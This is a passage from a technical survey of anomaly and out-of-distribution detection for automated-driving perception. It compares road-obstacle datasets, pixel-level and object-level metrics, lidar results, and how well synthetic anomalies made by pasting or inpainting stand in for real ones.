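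To reduce wrong boxes, Wu and colleagues collected about 2,000 pictures of objects that resemble known classes, then trained the detector for 20 more rounds to treat these objects as background. The table shows how many boxes a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K drew on the cleaned sets.

| | Resembling known classes | More distant |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 708 | 641 |
| Original with a nearest-neighbour OOD score | 297 | 290 |
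| Retrained detector | 145 | 136 |
| Retrained with the OOD score | 78 | 83 |

Retraining and the OOD score together removed 88% of the wrong boxes, and average precision on known objects fell by about one percentage point. The later article reports reductions of 72% to 91% across three types of detector and both training sets.

Training a detector to treat unknown objects as background is useful when a wrong box does harm, such as when a car brakes for an advertisement mistaken for a pedestrian. It may make things worse when the unknown object is a dog in the lane. The original detector might have labeled the dog a pedestrian, and the car would have braked. The retrained detector draws no box, so the car has no detection to brake for, but the benchmark scores the missing box as an improvement.

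Ilyas and colleagues inserted generated objects into street scenes and trained a detector to find them as an additional class, "unknown". They then tested it on real road images with known and unknown objects in the same scene, and compared it with VOS trained on the same original scenes.

| Test set | Unknown objects found by VOS | Found with the additional class |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 2.9% | 85.2% |
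| LostAndFound | 17.3% | 64.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 39.8% | 57.3% |

The detector's average precision on known objects was 40.6%, compared with 42.0% for VOS. Its additional detections came with many false boxes, with 2,565 on LostAndFound, where it found 1,245 objects. Even so, a benchmark that counts only wrong boxes on OOD images would count most of the objects this detector found as errors, unless the benchmark treated the label "unknown" as correct.

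### Differences between the datasets

The standard test takes known and unknown objects from different collections, so detectors can use the same shortcuts described for image classifiers. Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, argue that detectors then look robust mainly because they exploit the change of dataset. They propose taking known and unknown objects from a single test collection that differs from the training data. Existing methods did much worse under these conditions.

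Lee, Park and Kang tested PLUM for this problem. For each detected object, they placed a box of the same size on an empty part of the same image. A score that responds only to objects should not separate the empty boxes of normal images from those of OOD images, so its AUROC should be 50%. For PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages it was 73.5%, so part of PLUM's 94.5% on this pair could come from differences between the images rather than the objects. For the other three pairs, it was within six points of 50%. This is reassuring for BDD100K, whose road scenes look so different from web photographs, but the result applies only to PLUM.

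### Size, distance and time

Box size affects the scores even for known objects. Lee, Park and Kang used one threshold for all boxes, set to flag about 5% of known objects, but the share flagged ranged from almost none to 36.6% across groups of BDD100K boxes. Small boxes and boxes cut off by the image edge were the most likely to cause false alarms. In driving, these boxes could contain distant pedestrians and people stepping into view from the side.

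PLUM therefore compares each box only with known objects of similar size and the same contact with the image edge. This brought the false alarm rate on BDD100K to between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group. On PASCAL-VOC, it also raised the average AUROC from 74.2% to 93.0%, which means that much of the distance score's apparent weakness came from comparing boxes of different sizes.

Box size is only a rough substitute for distance. A nearby child and a distant truck can fill boxes of the same height, and COCO and OpenImages don't record how far objects are from the camera. Their photographers also tended to center the object and stand fairly close to it, whereas a car needs to notice a dog while it is still far away and small in the image. The benchmark can't measure the distance at which a detector first finds an unknown object, or weight misses by how close the object is. CODA, a collection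 of unusual objects from real driving recordings, at least shows them from a vehicle's viewpoint.

The standard test also uses unrelated still images, so it doesn't measure whether a detector misses an object briefly or for the whole time it is in view. Suppose ten dogs each stay in view for 30 frames, and the detector finds an unknown object in half of the 300 frames. Unknown recall is 50% whether it finds every dog in every second frame or finds five dogs in all their frames and never finds the other five. In the first case, a tracking system could probably still detect all ten dogs reliably.

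## Real recordings of unusual objects for camera and lidar

Unlike photographs from the web, recordings from a moving car can show how early the car would notice a dog on the road, but unusual objects rarely turn up while researchers are filming. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded several hours of ordinary driving, but only two of their 70 labelled sequences containing anomalies came from it. They staged the other 68 by putting objects such as buckets and chairs on quiet roads. Most other datasets also rely on staging, though some researchers search existing driving data or collect pictures from the web.

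### The main datasets

Lost and Found, one of the oldest camera datasets, shows small objects on German streets. It uses the same recording setup as Cityscapes, so its images suit the many segmentation networks trained on that dataset. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that its labels treat children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in Cityscapes. They left the affected images out of their own tests, which reduced the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043. Fishyscapes, a benchmark that also has pasted objects, takes its real ones from Lost and Found images with corrected labels.

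Chan and colleagues added two datasets of their own and kept the labels private. RoadAnomaly21 contains web photographs of animals, unusual vehicles and other things that fit no Cityscapes class. These can appear anywhere in the image. RoadObstacle21 shows objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on roads. Only the road area is evaluated, and any object on it counts as an obstacle, even if the network was trained on its class.

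For tests on video, *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS), filmed as the camera moves towards an object from 20 metres away. The companion set, CARLA-WildLife (CWL), has 26 sequences from a driving simulator, with 18 types of object, including dogs and canoes.

For object detection, CODA takes corner cases from three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, and marks them with bounding boxes. The counts in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) add up to 5,937 objects in 1,500 frames. Nekrasov and colleagues object that some of these objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data. A network can then have seen many cones without learning a class for them, which makes cones a poor test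 of whether it can detect new objects.

STU was the first public dataset with real road anomalies and detailed lidar labels, but it was recorded in clear daytime weather. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) added night, rain and snow. It also kept the labels of known classes in scenes with anomalies, so one test can measure both anomaly detection and recognition of known classes.

| Set | Source of the anomalies | Sensors | Labels | Test frames | Variety |
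|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Staged | Stereo camera | Pixels | 1,203 | 13 scenes, 9 types of object |
| Fishyscapes, real part | Lost and Found | Camera | Pixels | 275, plus 100 public | 12 scenes, 7 types |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web photographs | Camera | Pixels | 100 | 100 scenes, 26 types |
| RoadObstacle21 | Staged | Camera | Pixels | 327 | 8 scenes, 31 types |
| SOS | Staged | Video camera | Pixels | 1,129 | 20 sequences, 13 types |
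| CODA, three parts | Existing driving data | Camera and lidar | Boxes | 1,500 | 5,937 objects |
| STU | Almost all staged | Lidar and 8 cameras | Lidar points | 8,022 | 51 sequences |
| DriveOSS | Staged and found | Lidar and 6 cameras | Lidar points | 3,759 | 16 sequences |

The number of frames is a poor measure of variety. Neighbouring frames of a video show nearly the same view, so the 1,203 test images of Lost and Found contain fewer types of object than the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21.

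### Scoring pixels and scoring objects

A segmentation network gives every pixel an unfamiliarity score, so researchers usually compute metrics over pixels. The main ones are average precision (AP, also called AUPR) and FPR95 with anomalous pixels as the positive class.

Suppose a two-million-pixel image shows a mattress just in front of the car, covering 40,000 pixels, and four bricks farther away, covering 500 each. Detector E gives the mattress the highest scores in the image and the bricks the lowest. Detector F does the opposite.

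| | E finds only the mattress | F finds only the bricks |
|---|---|---|
| AP over pixels | 95% | 6% |
| FPR95 over pixels | 0% | 100% |
| Objects found | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| F1 over objects | 33% | 89% |

The mattress has 95.2% of the anomalous pixels, so detector E reaches the 95% mark without finding any bricks. A car with detector E would stop for the mattress, but it would detect nothing if the road had only bricks, and the pixel scores don't reflect this failure.

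Chan and colleagues therefore also score components, meaning connected regions of anomalous pixels. For a true region $k$, let $\hat{K}(k)$ be all the predicted regions that touch it, and $A(k)$ the pixels of other true regions. Their adjusted intersection over union is

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

Leaving out $A(k)$ helps when one prediction covers two neighbouring objects. If two boxes of equal size stand side by side and one predicted region covers exactly both, the ordinary IoU is 50% for each box, while sIoU is 100%. That seems right for driving, which requires locating obstacles but not counting them.

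A true region counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above a limit $\tau$, and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted region is a false positive (FP) if the share of its pixels that lie on true anomalies is at most $\tau$. Then

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

and the final score averages this over values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Computing component scores requires a threshold to turn pixel scores into regions. By default, Chan and colleagues use the threshold with the best F1 over the test pixels, which a developer can't know in advance. Large objects also dominate this choice, so the threshold may suit them better than small objects.

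On RoadObstacle21, the two kinds of score rank some of the best methods from 2021 differently. Road inpainting fills in patches of road from their surroundings and compares the result with the real image. SynBoost compares the image with one regenerated from the network's segmentation. Maximised entropy trains the network to make uncertain predictions on objects from COCO. The last three columns use component metrics, with $\tau = 0.5$ for the counts.

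| Method | AP | FPR95 | Obstacles found, of 388 | False regions | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 62 | 1,503 | 6.9% |
| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 257 | 586 | 40.2% |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 3.1% | 203 | 363 | 40.4% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 211 | 158 | 54.2% |

Road inpainting found the most obstacles, even though its AP was more than 30 points below the best and its FPR95 was the worst in the table. But it also produced almost two false regions per image. Maximised entropy, the best method overall, missed 177 obstacles by this criterion and produced about one false region for every two images.

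Its FPR95 is 0.8%, but at the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, about 73% of the flagged pixels would be ordinary road. This is because normal road covers 39% of the image area in this set and obstacles cover only 0.12%.

The 2026 results of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that detectors have improved since, but the study matched boxes instead of regions, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

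The method with the highest AP varies even among these road datasets. In Chan and colleagues' comparison, road inpainting leads on Lost and Found with 83.0%, SynBoost on the public Fishyscapes images with 64.9%, and maximised entropy on RoadObstacle21. Maximised entropy scores 77.9% on Lost and Found but 44.3% on Fishyscapes, although the Fishyscapes images come from Lost and Found. The Lost and Found evaluation covers only the road, while the Fishyscapes evaluation also covers most of the surroundings, where house fronts and street furniture can set off false alarms. Results for the road alone are therefore more relevant to a developer who plans to run a detector only on the road ahead.

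### Distance and time in video

SOS records the distance to each object, so its real data can show the effect of size. Maag and colleagues used maximised entropy, then applied a filter to remove predicted regions that were likely to be false. The F1 column below uses a filter trained on other SOS sequences.

| Distance to the object | AP | FPR95 | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 m | 82.5% | 1.5% | 49.2% |
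| 4–8 m | 57.4% | 0.8% | 50.0% |
| 8–12 m | 45.8% | 0.7% | 40.8% |
| 12–16 m | 31.6% | 1.0% | 30.6% |
| 16–20 m | 24.3% | 2.9% | 29.5% |
| All | 85.6% | 1.3% | 50.3% |

An object 2 metres away covers about 81 times as many pixels as the same object at 18 metres. The overall AP of 85.6% therefore mostly measures detection of objects that the car is about to hit. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds and needs about 14 metres to stop once it is braking hard. The AP in the bottom distance band, the one that matters at that speed, is 24.3%.

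The fall in AP somewhat exaggerates the problem. Distant objects have few pixels, so the same rate of false flags among road pixels lowers precision more. This probably also explains why AP is higher for all distances combined than in any single band. FPR95 doesn't depend on the number of anomalous pixels and changes much less, while component F1 falls from about 50% to 30%. In the furthest band of the simulated CWL, from 40 to 65 metres, FPR95 is only 2.4%, but component F1 is 12%.

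Results by object type show the same effect. The method had an AP of 87.2% on umbrellas and 3.1% on bottles, but its component F1 scores were fairly close, at 30.8% and 25.9%. It did badly on crutches by both measures, with an AP of 0.5% and an F1 of zero. Maag and colleagues found that flat and narrow objects were generally the hardest.

Video also shows whether a detector misses an object occasionally or never detects it. Of the 26 objects in SOS, the system tracked ten for at least 80% of the frames in which they appeared, 13 for between 20% and 80%, and three for less than 20%. The test was small, though, because SOS labels every eighth frame at 25 frames a second, which puts its total length at only about six minutes.

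### What lidar adds and loses

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points with precise positions. This helps with some of the camera's weaknesses. A dark patch of asphalt may look like an object in a photograph, but its lidar points lie flat on the road. Lidar also works at night because it emits its own light.

Lidar loses detail, especially at a distance. If a scanner's pulses are 0.35° apart vertically and 0.2° apart horizontally, a cardboard box 40 cm wide and high returns about 75 points at 10 metres. At 50 metres it returns about three, too few to show its shape. Lidar doesn't record colour or printing, so the only other cue is how strongly the box reflects the laser. A folded carton lying on the road hardly changes the geometry.

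A scan in STU has around 100,000 points, and typically a few dozen of them belong to an anomaly. Nekrasov and colleagues labelled objects up to 150 metres away but score only those within 50 metres that have at least five points. The box in the example would no longer be scored beyond about 39 metres. These limits reasonably avoid penalising detectors for objects that the sensor barely registers, but a car can still hit those objects, so the score measures only the detector, not the whole sensing system.

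The network can misclassify even objects that return many points. Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair on the road that their network confidently classified as a vehicle. Such confident errors help explain why the best of their first baselines had an AP of only 5.2%.

Scores then rose quickly. Mosco and colleagues introduced LIDO, which learns a typical feature vector for each known class and flags points that match none of them. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced NDP, which learns how the network's outputs are usually distributed for each class and uses this to correct the anomaly score. The table gives results on STU's hidden test set.

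| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Objects found | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 84.5% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 26.1% | About 2,300 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 86.7% | 58.1% | 5.2% | 16.8% | About 200 |
| LIDO | 93.7% | 34.3% | 15.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| NDP | 99.3% | 3.3% | 61.3% | 25.6% | About 40 |

The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1 over objects. NDP raises far fewer false alarms than the simple largest-logit score, but it finds no more objects. Although its AUROC is 99.3%, it still fails to outline about three in four objects.

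Some of the missed objects may have been partly flagged, because an object counts as found only if the predicted points overlap the true ones by at least 50%. Li and colleagues list inaccurate boundaries as a weakness of their method. A car might brake just as well if only half of a chair is detected, so the recall of 25.6% probably understates how often the method would give a warning. But the AUROC is much too optimistic. An FPR95 of 3.3% means roughly 3,300 false points in a scan of 100,000.

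Much of NDP's success comes from its training. Li and colleagues take ordinary scans, raise irregular patches of the road surface and train the network to treat these bumps as anomalies. On the validation set, training with the bumps alone gave an AP of 67.1%, compared with 2.1% for training with unlabelled real objects such as bins and parking meters. In a lidar scan, an object on a flat road looks much like a bump, so this training suits the test very well. It may work less well for hazards that hang above the road or stretch across it.

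The results on DriveOSS are much lower, although Yan and colleagues' comparison does not include NDP. LIDO had the best AUROC, 91.7%, with an AP of 4.4%. Another method had the best AP, 12.6%, but had to flag every normal point to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so a developer who needs high recall could not rely on AP alone to choose a detector.

DriveOSS also tests whether a threshold carries over to new scenes. Yan and colleagues set each threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous points in the validation scenes and kept it for the test scenes. With LIDO, the IoU between flagged and anomalous points was 1.07%, so about 99 in 100 flagged points were false alarms. These flags also replaced correct class predictions, and the mean IoU on known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0%.

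Adding camera images to lidar did not reliably improve anomaly detection. When Yan and colleagues added them to one network's input, its mean IoU on known classes in familiar scenes rose by 13.5 points, but its AUROC for anomalies fell with all five scores they tried, including a drop of 23.5 points with the energy score. For a different network, adding cameras raised the energy score's AUROC by 28 points. Two sensors provide more information about an unknown object, but training a network only to classify known objects does not ensure that it retains this information.

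A detector could fail completely at night with little change in its overall AP, because night scenes contain under 4% of the anomalous points. Clear-weather scenes contain 77% of them but make up 47% of the test frames.

### What happens to automated cars on the road

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited by Nekrasov and colleagues. These figures support testing with buckets and ladders, but they come from traffic with human drivers, who may overlook different things than a neural network does.

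Counts for automated vehicles are harder to interpret. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento et al., 2025) cites 415 incidents involving Waymo's cars that were reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2021 and June 2024. In many of them, a human driver ran into the Waymo car, for example from behind or after running a red light. An anomaly detector has no bearing on such a crash. Developers therefore can't use the total to determine how often unfamiliar objects cause harm, or whether perception or planning is at fault when they do.

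That distinction determines whether a better detector would have helped. Suppose a car drives into a chain across the entrance to a car park. If the chain never appeared among the detected objects, perception failed. If it did appear but the planner treated it as drivable, a higher AP would not have prevented the collision. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the car's log, with the distance at which the chain was first detected, the class the system gave it and the planner's response.

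The datasets' labelling rules also suit some hazards better than others. RoadObstacle21 counts objects surrounded by road, so a chain or closed gate that spans the road doesn't clearly qualify. In DriveOSS, "fence" is one of the 19 known classes. If the annotators put a gate in that class, flagging it would count as a false alarm even if it blocked the lane.

A flooded road isn't an object, and RoadObstacle21 explicitly treats patches of road that look different as drivable. That is sensible for a repair in the asphalt but wrong for deep water. Lidar may not help much, since still water can reflect the laser away from the sensor, leaving a hole in the point cloud with no labelled points for a metric to count. Lidar can also miss most of a thin chain. At 20 metres, a chain 2 cm thick covers 0.06° of the view, so most of it can hang between two rows of pulses that are 0.35° apart.

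STU's definition also leaves out collisions between other vehicles and unexpected behaviour by drivers. These exclusions are reasonable for a dataset about debris, but a good score on debris is weak evidence that a method will detect gates or floods.

### How the choice of recordings affects the scores

Staging gives researchers control over the object and the distance but removes much of what makes driving difficult. For STU, two people kept watch at either end of a quiet road, and the team stopped recording and removed the object whenever a vehicle approached. The recording car drove at no more than 50 km/h. In traffic, another car may hide a fallen ladder until the last moment, and the ladder may still be sliding. Maag and colleagues filmed moving dogs and balls in 44 further sequences but published them without labels, so nobody can compute a detection rate from them.

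Researchers also choose objects they own and can carry, so their datasets contain many buckets, boxes and toys but few dead deer or piles of spilled gravel. Web photographs show more animals and odd vehicles, but people tend to photograph striking things up close. The average anomaly covers 4.1% of the image in RoadAnomaly21, compared with 0.1% in RoadObstacle21.

False alarm rates also depend on where the recordings were made. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) reports that several methods trained on German street videos all predicted many false obstacles on Indian roads, and more at night. Most of the camera sets above come from Germany or Switzerland, like the usual training data, so false alarm rates measured on them may be too low for a car that drives elsewhere.

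Searching existing recordings avoids staging, but the resulting test depends on how the search works. Suppose the recordings contain 100 unusual objects, and detectors G and H each miss 20 of them, including ten that both miss. Each has a recall of 80%. If the curators keep only the 20 objects that G missed, G's recall falls to zero and H's to 50%, although neither detector is better than the other. Recall on a set built this way, such as CODA, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether a detector was used in the search and whether it is related to the detectors under test.

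Labels can also introduce a weaker form of this bias. Nekrasov and colleagues checked what their baseline methods flagged and marked objects such as bins and parking meters as "unlabelled", which excludes them from scoring. This is fair because the network had seen such objects in training without learning their class. But the check only finds objects that the baselines flagged. If a new detector flags a different kind of street furniture that the annotators left among the normal points, it counts as a false alarm, even though similar detections by the baselines were excluded.

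The obvious remedy is to record whatever a fleet of cars encounters and have people review the footage without a detector's help. At STU's rate of two sequences from several hours of driving, a large natural test set would take a great deal of driving and reviewing. DriveOSS allows an easier check because it contains both staged anomalies and ones the team came across by chance. Yan and colleagues combine the two in their main results, but separate scores would show whether detectors that find staged anomalies also find the others.

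## Synthetic anomalies and what they can stand in for

Cars encounter unusual objects so rarely that many researchers make test anomalies with software. They can put a dog on any street, at any distance and in any weather, and they know which pixels it covers. But the software can introduce flaws, such as a hard outline or a missing shadow, and a detector may respond to those flaws instead of the dog. Shimanuki and colleagues reviewed 110 studies of corner cases, 87 of which identify or generate such cases. Their review lists the gap between simulated and real data among the limitations these studies discuss.

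### How researchers make them

| Method | What the researcher controls | Labels that come free | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a whole image | Type and strength of the change | All labels of the original image | Artificial noise patterns, extra compression |
| Pasting an object into a real frame | Object, position and size | The object's outline and the scene's labels | Hard edges, wrong colour or sharpness, no shadow |
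| Rendering an object into a real frame | Also its pose and lighting | Also its distance and pose | Clean surfaces without camera noise |
| Inpainting with a diffusion model | Region and a text description | A rough outline, drawn by a second model | Altered texture in and around the object |
| Simulating the whole scene | Everything, including what happens next | Everything | A rendered look throughout |

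Corruptions alter an existing photograph. For fog, a common formula is

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

where $J$ is the clear image, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $\beta$ its density and $d(x)$ the distance to whatever pixel $x$ shows. With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22% of their contrast, and one 150 metres away keeps 1%. The free label is still "pedestrian" in the second case, although there is almost nothing left to see. Errors in the distances also produce patches of fog with the wrong density, and the formula leaves out headlight glare and water on the lens.

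*A-BDD* (2024), which presents a set of driving photographs with generated weather, measures how close that weather comes to the real thing. It uses the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of two image collections' features in a pretrained network:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

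The closest synthetic rain from a common open-source tool had an FID of 80.9 from real rain, and 27 of the 35 A-BDD sets had a lower one. A low FID doesn't guarantee that a detector will respond to synthetic and real rain in the same way, because the detector may use features that the FID network doesn't capture. Computing FID also takes many real images. BDD100K has only about 50 foggy images, which is too few, so FID can be unavailable for the very conditions that developers most want to generate.

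Fishyscapes Static is the best-known dataset made by pasting objects into driving scenes. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues cut animals, sofas, boats and other objects out of PASCAL-VOC photographs and placed them in Cityscapes frames. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that the resulting images have complete pixel labels because the Cityscapes scenes were already labelled. But all the scenes come from clear days, and the fog in some of them is artificial.

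Blum and colleagues chose the sizes and positions of pasted objects largely at random, which can make the objects easier to detect. On a flat road, with a level camera, an object's height in pixels equals its real height divided by the camera's height, times the number of pixels from the horizon down to its base. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, a 60 cm dog whose feet are 100 pixels below the horizon should be 40 pixels tall. A dog pasted there at 200 pixels tall would be easier to notice than any real dog in that place.

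Results on rendered anomalies are hard to interpret when all the known objects are photographs. Blei, Jourdan and Gählert (2022), in *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection*, trained an object detector for drones with renderings of five 3D models as unknown objects, then tested it with renderings of three others. Their method raised a measure of how well the detector separates unknown from known objects from 0.184 to 0.556. However, every known object was a photograph, so the network may have learned to recognise rendering. Adding renderings of known aircraft to the test would help show whether it had.

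Diffusion models, which generate images from text by gradually removing noise, can draw an object directly into a scene. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, do this in four steps:

1. A segmentation model finds the road, and the software picks a region on it.
2. The diffusion model fills the region according to a prompt such as "a good photo of a cat".
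3. The segmentation model outlines the new object. If it finds none, the software discards the image.
4. The software blends the object into the original frame with a soft edge.

The diffusion model adapts the lighting, so objects in night scenes are dark, and the blending keeps some shadows and reflections. But the third step may make the test too easy, because along with failed drawings it probably removes some small or half-hidden objects that the segmentation model couldn't find.

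In a full simulation, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Virtual KITTI, one of the datasets in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), shows every frame in six conditions, including sun, fog and rain, whereas a real camera can record a given moment in only one. A detector trained on photographs might flag every rendered frame, though, so researchers often train in the simulator too, as Grewal and colleagues did with their steering networks. The results then describe a detector trained without any images of real roads.

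### Pasted and real objects in Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues tested eleven scores on both the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static and the real ones of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and the table shows seven of these scores. Two estimate the density of a network's features at several layers. The Bayesian network repeats its prediction with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions disagree. The void class is an extra output trained on the parts of Cityscapes that belong to no class, and the Dirichlet network learns to be uncertain on those same parts. FPR95 is again a false alarm rate over pixels.

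| Score | AP, pasted | AP, real | FPR95, pasted | FPR95, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density, all layers must agree | 62.1% | 4.3% | 17.4% | 47.2% |
| Feature density, weighted layers | 57.2% | 4.7% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| Bayesian network | 48.7% | 9.8% | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| Void class | 45.0% | 10.3% | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44.0% | 3.5% | 20.2% | 30.0% |
| Dirichlet network | 31.3% | 34.3% | 84.6% | 47.4% |
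| Maximum softmax | 12.9% | 1.8% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

A developer who relied on the pasted objects would choose the first score, but its FPR95 on real objects is worse than that of maximum softmax. The Dirichlet network ranks seventh of the eleven by AP on pasted objects but first by a wide margin on real ones. The two AP rankings still have a correlation of 0.65, so results on pasted objects are somewhat informative about results on real ones.

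The drop in AP from Static to Lost and Found greatly exaggerates the difference between them, because anomalies cover about 2.5% of the scored pixels in Static and 0.3% in Lost and Found. A detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 20% on both would have a precision of 11% on Static and 1.4% on Lost and Found. FPR95 doesn't depend on the share of anomalous pixels, and it still rises for every score in the table except the Dirichlet network's. Some of that rise may come from the scenes and objects. Chan and colleagues found little variety in the size of the real objects, and the real frames show car parks, industrial areas and small residential streets, unlike most of Cityscapes.

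A change to the benchmark itself gives cleaner evidence. Fishyscapes Web pastes in new objects from the internet every few months. For the June 2019 edition, Blum and colleagues improved the blending, adding motion blur, blur that depends on position, and glow. FPR95 changed as follows:

| Score | March, simpler blending | June, better blending | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density, all layers must agree | 9.3% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
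| Feature density, weighted layers | 6.0% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.7% | 33.1% | 30.0% |
| Void class | 13.3% | 14.7% | 22.1% |
| Bayesian network | 15.9% | 15.3% | 38.5% |

The objects also changed between March and June, but the last two scores hardly moved, so harder objects probably don't explain the change in the feature-based scores. Those scores had apparently been detecting bad blending. With better blending, their error rates on pasted objects came within about three points of those on real objects, though the close match may be partly luck. The Bayesian network's error rate on pasted objects stayed 23 points below its rate on real ones, so even with better blending, pasted objects were a poor substitute for real ones when testing that detector.

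Newer methods have narrowed the gap, and pasted objects are not always the easier test. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 95.3% on the pasted objects and 93.1% on the real ones, but its false positive rate is lower on the real set, at 0.06% compared with 0.27%.

### Inpainted objects and real test sets

De Jorge and colleagues built a test set by inpainting 25 kinds of unknown object, such as wild animals and rubbish bags, into Cityscapes frames. They also further trained three existing detectors on either pasted or inpainted objects. The table shows two of these detectors, and its real objects come from Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

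| Detector | Extra training | AP, inpainted | AP, real | FPR95, inpainted | FPR95, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | None | 35.4% | 36.8% | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Pasted objects | 93.9% | 64.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Inpainted objects | 94.7% | 73.0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| RPL | None | 13.8% | 1.6% | 44.9% | 66.3% |
| RPL | Pasted objects | 88.4% | 58.4% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
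| RPL | Inpainted objects | 94.3% | 69.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Without extra training, Mask2Anomaly had nearly the same results on inpainted and real objects. After training on pasted objects, its FPR95 fell from 13.1% to 0.5% on inpainted objects but only from 13.9% to 13.1% on real ones. A developer who had validated the inpainted set on the first version would have greatly underestimated the second version's error rate on real objects. De Jorge and colleagues conclude that their test sets accurately reflect what detectors can do, because extra training helps on both sets. The table supports this for the order of the three training methods, but not for the error rates.

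The cause of the difference is less clear. Training on synthetic objects may teach a detector to look for traces that pasting and inpainting share, but the real objects are also unusually small, which could contribute to the difference. On RoadObstacle21, another real set, the same training on pasted objects cut Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 from 6.9% to 0.4%. De Jorge and colleagues also inpainted known objects, such as cars and people, and counted them as normal. If these covered about as many pixels as the unknown objects, a detector that flagged everything inpainted would have a precision of about 50%, so an AP of 94% would require more than detecting inpainting.

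Inpainting can also put the same kinds of object in different surroundings. With the same list of objects each time, Mask2Anomaly trained on pasted objects reached an AP of 93.9% in Cityscapes frames, 85.5% on Indian roads and 72.8% in ACDC, a collection of street scenes recorded in bad weather and at night. De Jorge and colleagues found that anomalous pixels scored high everywhere, while the scores of normal pixels rose in unfamiliar surroundings. A developer can therefore attribute the drop in AP to false alarms, which would be hard to establish with staged objects.

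*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates the weather as well. Its model draws a whole street from a map of its parts and a description such as "tunnel, rainy", then inpaints one of 93 kinds of object. Training with these images modestly improved four detectors on real test sets. For example, RbA's AP on the RoadAnomaly photographs rose from 78.3% to 81.3%. On the generated test set, the average FPR95 was 7.8% in clear weather and 11.0% in bad weather, but the difference could also reflect how well the model draws rain. The 1,200 test images come from the pool of 10,230 training images, so they can't fairly test a detector trained on the whole pool.

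Good results from training on synthetic anomalies don't show that synthetic tests are accurate. The training can help even if the examples look odd, as long as it makes the network less confident about anything unfamiliar. In the 2026 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, for instance, training on generated objects greatly increased the number of real objects the detector found. The requirement for testing is stricter, because a synthetic test is accurate only if the detector misses synthetic objects about as often as real ones.

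### Generated weather and attacks

A benchmark presented at the AST 2026 software-testing conference compares nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. It creates anomalies by applying three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks to these images. The four families of detectors use reconstruction error, probability density, distance in feature space, and generative adversarial networks, in which a generator trains against a second network that classifies images as real or generated.

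Distance-based detectors did best overall and were the most consistent, closely followed by density-based ones. The other two families varied more, especially under attacks and complex changes. The comparison also covers computing time and F1 scores at five thresholds, which makes it more useful to developers than one based on AUROC alone.

This is good evidence about which detectors notice these seven changes, but not about which would notice a dog, because none of the changes adds an unknown object. In Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's experiments on ImageNet, nearest neighbours and other feature-based scores were also among the most likely to flag a mere change of style. That sensitivity helps here because the benchmark counts changed weather as anomalous, but it would cause false alarms if the car could drive safely in that weather. The benchmark result also may not carry over to real weather.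 Keser and colleagues' monitor did much better on synthetic raindrops than on real rain, although these are not quite the same condition.

### Unfamiliar scenarios in a simulator

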